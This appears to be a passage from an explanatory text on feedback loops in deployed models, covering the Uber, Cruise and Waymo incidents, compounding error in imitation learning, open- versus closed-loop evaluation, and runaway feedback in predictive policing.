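The NTSB's recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of how much each stage mattered. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 without exceeding either of Uber's limits. At 1.2 seconds, only 22 metres remained. Even immediate braking at Uber's cap would have taken 27 metres. Braking at 0.92 g, the average that local police estimated the car could achieve on that road, would have taken about 21. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit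 her, though much more slowly. The late prediction left little room to stop, and the cap and the pause removed the rest.

The car also had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, but Uber's software deactivated it whenever the automated driving system was on. It did this because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands if both sent them. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

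Uber's design relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. During the roughly half-hour that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time, and phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB also criticised the company, which had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked whether the remaining one was paying attention.

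After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes. It also allowed the software to brake up to the cap even when braking could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it. Uber put a second operator back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. It told investigators that the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's own estimate, but it is consistent with the radar having detected the woman even earlier.

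### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It should have stayed where it was, but it pulled over towards the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

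Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the software had accurately tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian before they collided. Its errors came later, and Carrier Management (2024) lists three: the software did not detect where the woman was, it misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and it was wrong about the car's own position. The software classified the event as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

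The steering and the motor carried out this command as intended. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another vehicle, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. The software moved the car without establishing this, on the false assumption that a car could safely drive away after registering a side impact. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023 and changed it so that a car stays where it is after this kind of collision.

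California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation of this charge. The lawyers concluded that Cruise's staff had intended to inform officials by playing a video of the whole accident in their meetings, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud because they expected the video to show it. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept the officials from seeing the video clearly.

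### People as actuators

Cruise's staff assumed that playing a video was enough to inform the people watching. Designers make a similar assumption whenever they rely on a person to act on a model's output. That person may misread the output, act on it too late or ignore it.

People can easily misread a number when its meaning isn't obvious. A risk score of 8 out of 10 may mean that a patient has a higher risk than 80% of other patients, but a busy doctor may read it as an 80% chance of dying. If deaths are rare, the true chance could be 2%.

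Responding late to a measurement can cause the same oscillation as a slow steering motor. Suppose a doctor raises a drug dose, then raises it again after seeing a poor blood result. If the blood sample dates from before the first increase, the doctor is correcting a problem that the first increase may already have fixed.

People often have good reasons for ignoring an output. For example, a hospital might have 1,000 patients, of whom ten will deteriorate during the day, and a model that detects eight of the ten but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. The staff receive 107 alerts, and 99 of them are false. If they become sceptical and act on only half the alerts, chosen more or less at random, about four of the ten patients will get help in time. Tested by itself, the model would still detect 80% of cases.

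With these invented figures, a less sensitive model could help more people. If a higher threshold cut detections to seven cases and false alarms to 50, and staff then trusted the model enough to act on 80% of alerts, between five and six patients would get help. A hospital would have to measure whether staff respond this way. Aiming for complete obedience would also be a mistake, since a person who can disregard an output may catch the model's errors.

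### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

When a Waymo driverless car can't determine how to proceed, it contacts a remote worker, who gives advice but does not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This arrangement failed on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes and junctions.

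Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases the software also asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had added these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

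Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The timeline supports the view that the queue for remote workers was a main cause of the stalls. If the cars had been unable to handle dark traffic lights, the trouble should have started at noon. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, attributed the evening's problems at a city hearing to the scale of the blackout and the software's caution at dark junctions. The sun had also set shortly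 before five, which may have lowered the software's confidence, but Waymo has published no data that would separate these effects. In comments to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, blamed how Waymo managed its operations and not the software in the cars.

We can't tell how many of the stalls the requests caused. Waymo recorded 1,593 events in which a car stopped for at least two minutes and, by the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help, but the company says these include stops for congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour. The figure also counts events rather than cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which cannot be right if only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area, as the company told the regulator.

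The trouble could start suddenly because a queue keeps growing once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose remote workers can together answer 40 requests a minute. The queue stays fairly short if 38 arrive each minute, but it grows by ten a minute if 50 arrive. After 20 minutes at that rate, 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. The remote workers are then a saturated actuator, even though each of them may be working as fast as before. Waymo said at the hearing in March 2026 that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That may be plenty when cars run into difficulties independently, but a power cut makes many cars request help at the same time.

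The stalls could also cause more stalls in a reinforcing loop. Waymo said in its filing that its waiting cars added to congestion and that congestion may have caused some of the stalls. Nobody has measured how strong this loop was.

The emergency services then had to wait for Waymo's staff too. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, including one that lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that its records are incomplete, because staff have more urgent work during an emergency, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

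Waymo's design assumed that a remote worker would answer promptly, so a car could safely stand still while it waited. Stopping is usually a reasonable fallback for one car, but it works much less well when dozens of cars stop at the same time on streets that ambulances need.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they make fewer requests. At the hearing, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no figures. A 2024 state law gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds, KQED reported. According to a letter from the state regulator, CPUC (2026), Waymo also supplied information in May about its procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions, after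 the regulator's staff asked for more information.

Fewer requests should shorten the queues, but the cars also cross more junctions where the traffic lights are out without checking with a remote worker. Waymo has not published how often remote workers said it was unsafe to go, so outsiders cannot judge how much protection the checks provided.

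## Why do small errors grow when a model's actions decide what it sees next?

Engineers often train a driving model by imitation learning, in which the model learns to copy an expert's actions. In the simplest version, called behaviour cloning, they record camera images and a human driver's actions, then train the model to predict the driver's action from each image. Once the model is driving, its own steering determines which images it receives.

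A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few images taken from the lane's edge. If a model trained on those recordings steers slightly too far left on a bend, the next image shows the road from an unfamiliar position. The model's next prediction is likely to be a little worse, which can take the car further from anything in the recordings. This can happen even when the sensors and steering work perfectly, without the delay that made the car in the last section oscillate. The model's own actions have caused a distribution shift, and researchers call the result compounding error.

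Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this in a racing game whose track floats in space. A model trained on a human player's laps kept falling off the track. More laps from the same player didn't help, because they were very similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a model trained to copy an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the model had no example of what to do when it was already touching an obstacle.

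### How fast can the cost grow?

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has *T* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let *ε* be the model's error rate on the states that the expert visits. If *J*(π) is the model's expected total cost and *J*(π*) is the expert's, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

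One factor of *T* comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other comes from the number of steps that mistake can spoil. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, there can be up to 100² × 0.01 = 100 additional failed steps, which is every step.

A model that is right on 99% of the steps along the expert's path can still fail at every step when it acts on its own. In a 100-step task, this would happen if it always got the first step wrong and never returned to a familiar state. The outcome is less extreme if the errors are spread evenly. If each step carries a 1% chance of a first mistake and the model can never recover from one, it will fail on about 37 of 100 steps on average. Over ten steps, it will average only about 0.5 failures, so a task ten times as long leads to about 70 times as many failures.

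Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to the data, train again and repeat.

This is a deliberate retraining loop, in which the model chooses the situations but the expert supplies the answers. The corresponding bound, leaving out a constant that doesn't grow with *T*, is

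J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here *ε* is the error rate on states that the model reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. With *u* = 1, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds about one error to the total cost.

The improvement depends on *u* being small, as it is when an expert can quickly correct a mistake such as a drift within a lane. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as driving off a cliff would, *u* may be as large as *T* and the bound is again quadratic. The two values of *ε* may also differ, since DAgger requires the model to perform well in a wider range of states. In the racing game, Ross and colleagues added about one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the model no longer fell off the track.

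### Can plain copying be enough?

Many researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer DAgger over behavior cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue that the gap between the two methods is smaller than it looked. They don't dispute that, for a given error rate, total error can grow with the square of the task's length. But they study how many demonstrations a model needs to perform well, and find that the number depends on how developers measure error during training.

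They use the logarithmic loss, which at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's action. Adding these up over a demonstration gives minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so the model is trained to reproduce complete sequences. If the model matches the expert from start to finish in 99 runs out of 100, it loses on average at most 1% of the reward available in a run, however many steps the run has.

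With *n* demonstrations, a set Π of possible policies (rules for choosing actions) and a total reward of at most *R*, the copy's expected shortfall is at most of the order of

R · log|Π| / n

The older analysis had an extra factor of *T*. If the task gives a reward at every step, *R* grows with *T*, so the new result is linear in *T*, while the old one was quadratic.

The result requires that the model can represent the expert's policy, that it uses the same parameters at every step, and that the expert is deterministic. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can return. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. The experts in those tests were trained programs, whose policies are probably easier for a neural network to represent than a human driver's.

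A model can match an expert's chess moves or words exactly, but it will almost never output exactly the same steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some tasks with continuous actions, the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. A deviation of one millimetre that grows by 10% a step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

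The result holds even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves, and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. The proof uses two systems whose demonstrations are too similar for the learner to tell them apart. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but destabilise the other, so whatever the learner copies, it makes one of the two systems unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy the expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

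The theorem covers every training method that uses only demonstrations, but it applies to simple policies, which choose one action at a time and change it smoothly with the state. Simchowitz and colleagues give three ways round it:

- Action chunking, in which the model commits to several actions at once and carries them out without looking again.
- Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one.
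- Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states.

If the system is unstable, the first two may fail as well.

The two results are compatible. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a worst case, whereas Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions and its errors didn't grow with the length of the task. Neither result shows that a particular car will be safe, but the second gives developers a good reason to record drivers recovering from the edge of the lane.

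### Learning from one's own traces

A model trained to copy a driver can also fail because it has learned the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so a model that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road, that model doesn't brake, because the light stays off until it does. If the dashboard is hidden, the model has to rely on other cues, such as a pedestrian ahead.

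Causal confusion means mistaking something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. It's a particular risk in a control loop because later inputs contain evidence of past actions. Even without a brake light in its input, a model that receives its recent speeds can infer what the driver was just doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the resulting tendency to repeat the last action the copycat problem.

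A copycat rule, which always repeats the previous action, can look very accurate on recorded driving. If a one-minute recording has ten images a second and the driver brakes once for ten seconds, the rule is wrong on only two of the 600 images, when braking starts and when it stops, so it scores 99.7%. But if the rule controls a car that starts out moving with the brake off, the car will never brake, because the rule keeps repeating its own previous action.

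De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in several simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the inputs of models trained to imitate an expert. These models needed many more demonstrations than models without the extra input to reach the same performance, or never reached it. In the game Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better but played worse.

They also cite another team's results from driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that received the car's past path predicted the driver better on recorded data than a model without it, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 compared with 0.989. But when it drove, it covered 145 units of distance compared with 269, and averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, but the model with the past path did worse on every driving measure.

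DAgger can correct this mistake, because when the car approaches a pedestrian with its brake light off, the expert can label that situation "brake". However, it may be too dangerous to put a human driver in the situations that a half-trained model gets into. De Haan and colleagues instead train a network that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset by trying candidates on the task, or by asking the expert only about states on which the candidates disagree. On their simulated tasks, this approach needed far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger.

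### Why recorded data gives misleading scores

Developers usually test a driving model on recordings it wasn't trained on. This is open-loop evaluation: the next image is the same whatever the model does. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives a real or simulated car, and its actions determine what it sees. Open-loop tests are cheap and safe, but they can't show compounding error, and a copycat model that mostly repeats the previous action gets a nearly perfect score.

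Some widely used tests reward similar shortcuts. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that a model using only the car's own motion could match the best planning scores on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. Most driving in nuScenes is straightforward, so a car's recent movement is a good guide to where it goes next. More elaborate planners may rely on the same cue. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which badly corrupting the camera images barely changed the planners' output, while changing the speed input had a large effect.

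Harder recordings make open-loop tests a somewhat better guide to closed-loop driving. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models on more varied driving, and AD-MLP, which relies on the car's own motion and past path, came last in both the open-loop and closed-loop tests. But VAD had the lowest error on recorded data, while UniAD drove best in the closed-loop test. Both results provide little evidence of how the models handle emergencies. When another benchmark simulated collisions with stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicles, UniAD crashed in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%, according to *LaWanle* (2026).

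Recorded data can also penalise a good action because the expert happened to choose a different one. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives an example for a model that operates a computer screen. At first the model chooses the demonstrated action 20% of the time, an equally valid alternative 70% and a wrong action 10%. After further training the figures are 40%, 10% and 50%. The model now matches the recording twice as often, but its true success rate has fallen from 90% to 50%. In driving, other road users in a recording also don't react to what the model does, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out.

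### How well do the two kinds of test agree?

Several studies have measured the correlation between a model's score on recorded data and its performance in action. In the figures below, 1 means that better scores go perfectly with better performance, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means that models with better scores tend to perform worse.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error could drive very differently, but that a better choice of recordings and error measure improved the agreement between prediction error and driving performance. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on harder routes. They ran 82 models on 36 simulated routes, averaging 1.5 km, and gave each model a driving score that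 combined distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. Two measures that had done well in the earlier study had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with this score.

Their own measure reached 0.69. It gives more weight to errors in situations where the model is uncertain, which they detect by switching off random parts of the network and checking how much the output changes. The improvement is promising but not yet well established, because the 82 models were variants of one design and the measure combines several errors with weights chosen to work well. In a test with a small remote-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, ordinary action error predicted the driving score better than their measure did.

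When designs differ, the choice of measure matters a great deal for predicting closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results and found that the distance between the predicted and recorded paths had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving across seven models. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-lowest driving score. The score from the NAVSIM benchmark had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight models. NAVSIM checks whether a planned four-second path would hit anything or leave the road, and how much progress it makes.

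Eight models are too few to be conclusive, and Aich and colleagues found that NAVSIM's score predicted driving performance less well than their own measure did. NAVSIM's score can also favour excessive caution. The model SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, where it lost points for going too slowly.

The strongest evidence for testing on recorded data comes from comparing versions of a single design. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo technical report, found that prediction error and closed-loop failures in simulation both fell steadily as the company used more computing power for training. It concludes that open-loop performance, measured on recorded data, can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. This helps in deciding whether to train a larger version, but the two measures may agree only because extra training improves both.

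### Robots built on vision-language models

Many newer systems start from a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text before it is trained to act, and they have the same problem. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) gave such models three levels of open-loop driving questions and then had them drive. Better answers went with better driving, but the correlation fell from 0.66 for recognising what was in a scene to 0.60 for combining that information and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning.

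*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 versions of robot policies of this kind on 49 simulated tasks. Lower average error on recorded actions had a correlation of 0.61 with success. Among five versions trained on different amounts of data, the correlation was −0.90, so choosing the version with the lowest error would have been worse than choosing at random. Among three designs, the one with the lowest error succeeded 26 percentage points less often than the most successful one.

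Huang and colleagues think this happens because most of a recording shows movements that hardly affect the result. A robot can lift a bottle along many different paths, but it must place its gripper precisely to pick the bottle up. They used an AI system to mark the critical moments in each recording and measured error only at those moments, allowing for small differences in timing. This raised the overall correlation to 0.87.

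Some failures have no critical moment in the recording. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a cheap robot arm and drop it in a basket, then tested 82 trained versions in 930 trials. The policy with the lowest error on recorded actions succeeded in 3 of its 110 trials and never moved the arm in 96% of them.

In the demonstrations, the human operator waited briefly before moving the arm, so staying still was often the correct prediction for an arm at rest. On the robot, staying still produced another image of an arm at rest, which again favored staying still. This is close to the worst case behind Ross and Bagnell's bound, in which one mistake at the start makes every later step wrong. Testing on recorded data can't reveal this failure because the operator always moved eventually. When Cowling removed the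 waiting period from the training data, successes rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, although the scores on recorded data looked slightly worse.

Two of the policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, use vision-language models. With 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from trials in which SmolVLA never moved the arm. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of trials and π0.5 in 73%.

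Within each kind of policy, versions with lower error tended to succeed more often. But error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, and among versions trained on the same demonstrations, it was unrelated to success. Cowling studied one task on one robot arm, so the percentages may not carry over to other robots. The comparison across all four kinds is also imperfect, because the error covers 24 to 100 future steps depending on the policy, and later steps are harder to predict. Comparing SmolVLA with π0.5 avoids this problem, because both errors cover 50 steps.

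Testing a model in a realistic simulator can predict its real success much better than measuring its error on recorded actions, because the model's actions in the simulator decide what it sees next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives results from SIMPLER, a simulator whose images researchers match to a real robot's surroundings. Across six trained models that controlled the same type of Google robot, error on recorded actions had an average correlation of 0.31 with real success, while success in the simulator had a correlation of 0.92.

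## How does a model come to learn from its own decisions?

When developers retrain a model, the new data often comes from places or people that the old model selected. Researchers have studied this loop closely in predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) divides the incidents in police records into reported incidents, which residents tell the police about, and discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol. A burglary victim can call the police from any street, but people trading drugs don't want to report themselves, so the police mostly learn about the trade by being there.

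Police records of discovered incidents have selective labels, like the repayment records of a bank that learns only about the people it lent to. The bank knows whom it refused, so it can see that their outcomes are missing. But police can't tell from their records whether incidents are missing, because a street that no officer visits shows no discovered drug crime, just as a street without drugs would.

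### Oakland's drug records

The software company PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the expected rate of crime in the same area. For one area, the expected rate at time *t* is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is a background rate, and the sum covers every past incident, with incident *i* at time *t*ᵢ. Each recorded incident adds θ further incidents in total, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. With θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 per day, a new record raises the daily rate by 0.03 at first and by about half as much a week later. The formula treats every record alike, so a crime that an officer found because the software sent them there counts as much as one that a victim reported.

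In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where people used drugs by combining a simulated population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

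Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. This first run contained no feedback loop, because the algorithm's choices did not affect the records. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and included the extra crimes in the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted places and the rest then kept widening.

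The 20% is an assumption, so the second run shows what would follow if patrols found extra crime, but it isn't evidence that they do. Another objection is that PredPol didn't predict drug crime. Lum answered this and other objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the website of HRDAG, a group that analyses data on human rights. The researchers chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent check, which other crimes lack. Their estimate assumes that people commit drug offences roughly where they live. This is doubtful for dealing but more plausible for possession, which made up about 65% of the incidents. The second run doesn't depend on that estimate.

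### One officer, two areas and an urn

Ensign and colleagues reduced the loop to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn contains balls of two colours, one for each area. Every day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the area of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

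The proportion of each colour is both the model's estimate of the corresponding area's share of crime and the chance that a patrol goes there. Ensign and colleagues assume that an officer finds crime at the area's true rate, which favours the software. They count the system as successful if each area's share of patrols matches its share of crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the chance that the next added ball belongs to A equals A's current share of the urn. On average, a new ball leaves that share unchanged, so nothing pulls it towards the correct value of 50%. Each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills, so the share eventually settles at some value. If the urn started with *n*A balls for A and *n*B for B, that final value is random and follows a Beta(*n*A, *n*B) distribution.

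If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split of patrols between the two areas is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of them. Starting with more data makes the result more predictable but no more accurate. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If the urn started with those numbers, the first area's share of patrols would nearly always settle within about three percentage points of 62%, even if the two areas had identical crime rates.

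Now let the officer find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A's true share of crime is 10/21, or 47.6%. The chance that the next added ball belongs to A is

n_A·λ_A / (n_A·λ_A + n_B·λ_B)

where λ_A and λ_B are the two crime rates. If the urn starts out evenly divided, this chance is 47.6%, which is correct. But when A's share of the urn has fallen to 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls belong to A, and when its share has fallen to 45.2%, only 42.9% do. The difference in crime rates keeps counting again, because it has already affected where the officer goes. A's share keeps falling towards zero, and Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to B.

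"Eventually" can mean a very long time. By the time B's count has doubled, on average A's has grown by a factor of 1.88. If both areas start with 100 balls, B's count must reach about 8,650 before A's share drops to 40%, and a single officer would take more than 300 years to find that many crimes.

The process is much faster if the rates differ more and the software forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for the two Oakland areas, and gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent to the busier area converged on 100%, although the correct share was 56.7%.

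### What residents' reports change

Reports from residents arrive whichever area the officer visits, so they pull the urn back towards the true shares. Let *w* be the weight of reports in the data and 1 − *w* the weight of discoveries, and suppose both follow the true crime rates. If A receives a share *x* of the patrols, its expected daily gain is

x(1 − w)λ_A + wλ_A

The first term comes from patrols and the second from residents. B's gain has the same form, with 1 − *x* in place of *x*. The urn settles when the new balls have the same proportions as those already in it. This condition gives a quadratic equation, whose stable solution is

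x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ )

Here *s* is A's true share of crime, and κ compares the reports with the difference in discoveries:

κ = w(λ_A + λ_B) / ((1 − w)(λ_B − λ_A))

With equal weights and the rates of 10% and 11%, κ is 0.21/0.01 = 21. A's share of patrols is therefore 11 − √(121 − 10), or about 46.4%. The same calculation for other weights gives:

| Weight of residents' reports | A's final share of patrols |
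|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (the true share) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

A moderate number of reports is enough to prevent a runaway when crime rates are this close. The error is larger when the rates are further apart. If they are 10% and 20%, A's true share is 33.3%, but with equal weights A receives 26.8% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues point out that feedback does little harm when areas have similar crime rates, but a police department has little use for predictions in that case.

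How much crime data depends on reports is largely determined by the type of crime. Burglary data belongs near the top of the table because victims report most of the burglaries that police know about, while drug data belongs near the bottom because it depends much more on where officers look.

### Discounting the places a model visits often

Ensign and colleagues' correction adds one step to the urn model. When the officer finds a crime, the procedure draws a second ball and adds the new ball only if the second differs in colour from the first. This step discards a larger share of the crimes found in areas the officer visits more often.

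Suppose areas A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, but A receives 900 of 1,000 visits. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The extra step keeps a tenth of the discoveries in A and nine-tenths of those in B, which leaves nine in each. More generally, if *x* is the share of visits that go to A, and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, then A gains a ball with probability *x* · λ_A · (1 − *x*) and B with probability (1 − *x*) · λ_B · *x*. The ratio of gains is therefore λ_A to λ_B whatever *x* is. Reports don't need this correction because they don't depend on where the officer goes.

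The correction works on the data before the software receives it, so a police department could use it without access to the code. Ensign and colleagues tested it with PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years of patrols in Oakland. The patrol shares varied wildly from run to run without the correction, but stayed around the correct values, with some noise, when it was used. Some noise is to be expected because the method discarded 82 of the 100 discoveries in the example above. A department could keep them all by weighting each discovery in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol in that area, a standard method in survey statistics.

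Either version works only if every area has some chance of a visit. If the software always sends officers to the highest-ranked places, they make no discoveries elsewhere to reweight, and only occasional random patrols could provide any.

The department also has to know where its officers went. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (Los Angeles Police Commission, Office of the Inspector General, 2019) compared two systems that recorded how long officers spent in the places PredPol had selected. For one part of the city, the first system showed 3,877 hours in a year and the second showed 901. For another part, they showed 9 and 373. A correction based on such records could introduce a new error.

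Finally, the correction assumes that officers' findings and residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every area. If officers search more people per visit in one area, they will find more crime per visit there, and the corrected urn will treat the difference in searching as a difference in crime.

### The trial in Los Angeles

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, looked for bias in a trial with real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, 500 feet on each side, to patrol when they had time. Either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random, had chosen the boxes, and the officers did not know which. Two of the three researchers disclosed in the paper that they had co-founded PredPol and were directors of it.

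The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's map and days when they used the other map. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's map, but those boxes also had more crime. In the Southwest division, the algorithm's boxes had 208 arrests and 1,937 crimes, compared with 102 arrests and 993 crimes in the other map's boxes, so there was about one arrest for every ten crimes with either map.

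The trial had little power to detect a change in who was arrested. On the algorithm's days in Southwest, fewer than 8% of the division's 2,702 arrests were in the boxes, so even a large change there would hardly affect the total. Inside the boxes, there were too few arrests for a precise comparison. Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. By a standard calculation, these figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points in the Black share under the algorithm to a rise of 17.

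The trial was even less suited to detecting a feedback loop, because it switched between the two kinds of map from day to day. Crimes that police recorded one day were still in the database the next, and presumably both the algorithm and the analysts used them. If patrols had slowly concentrated the records in certain streets, both kinds of map would have shifted together and the comparison would have shown no difference.

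Brantingham and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest, and that they couldn't tell whether the arrests under both kinds of map were biased to begin with. They restrict their conclusion to the crimes in the trial (burglary, car theft and theft from cars) and say that pessimism may be warranted if software uses arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to record.

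The Los Angeles result is compatible with the Oakland simulation because victims report most burglaries and car thefts, and the urn model predicts only weak feedback when most of the data comes from victims' reports.

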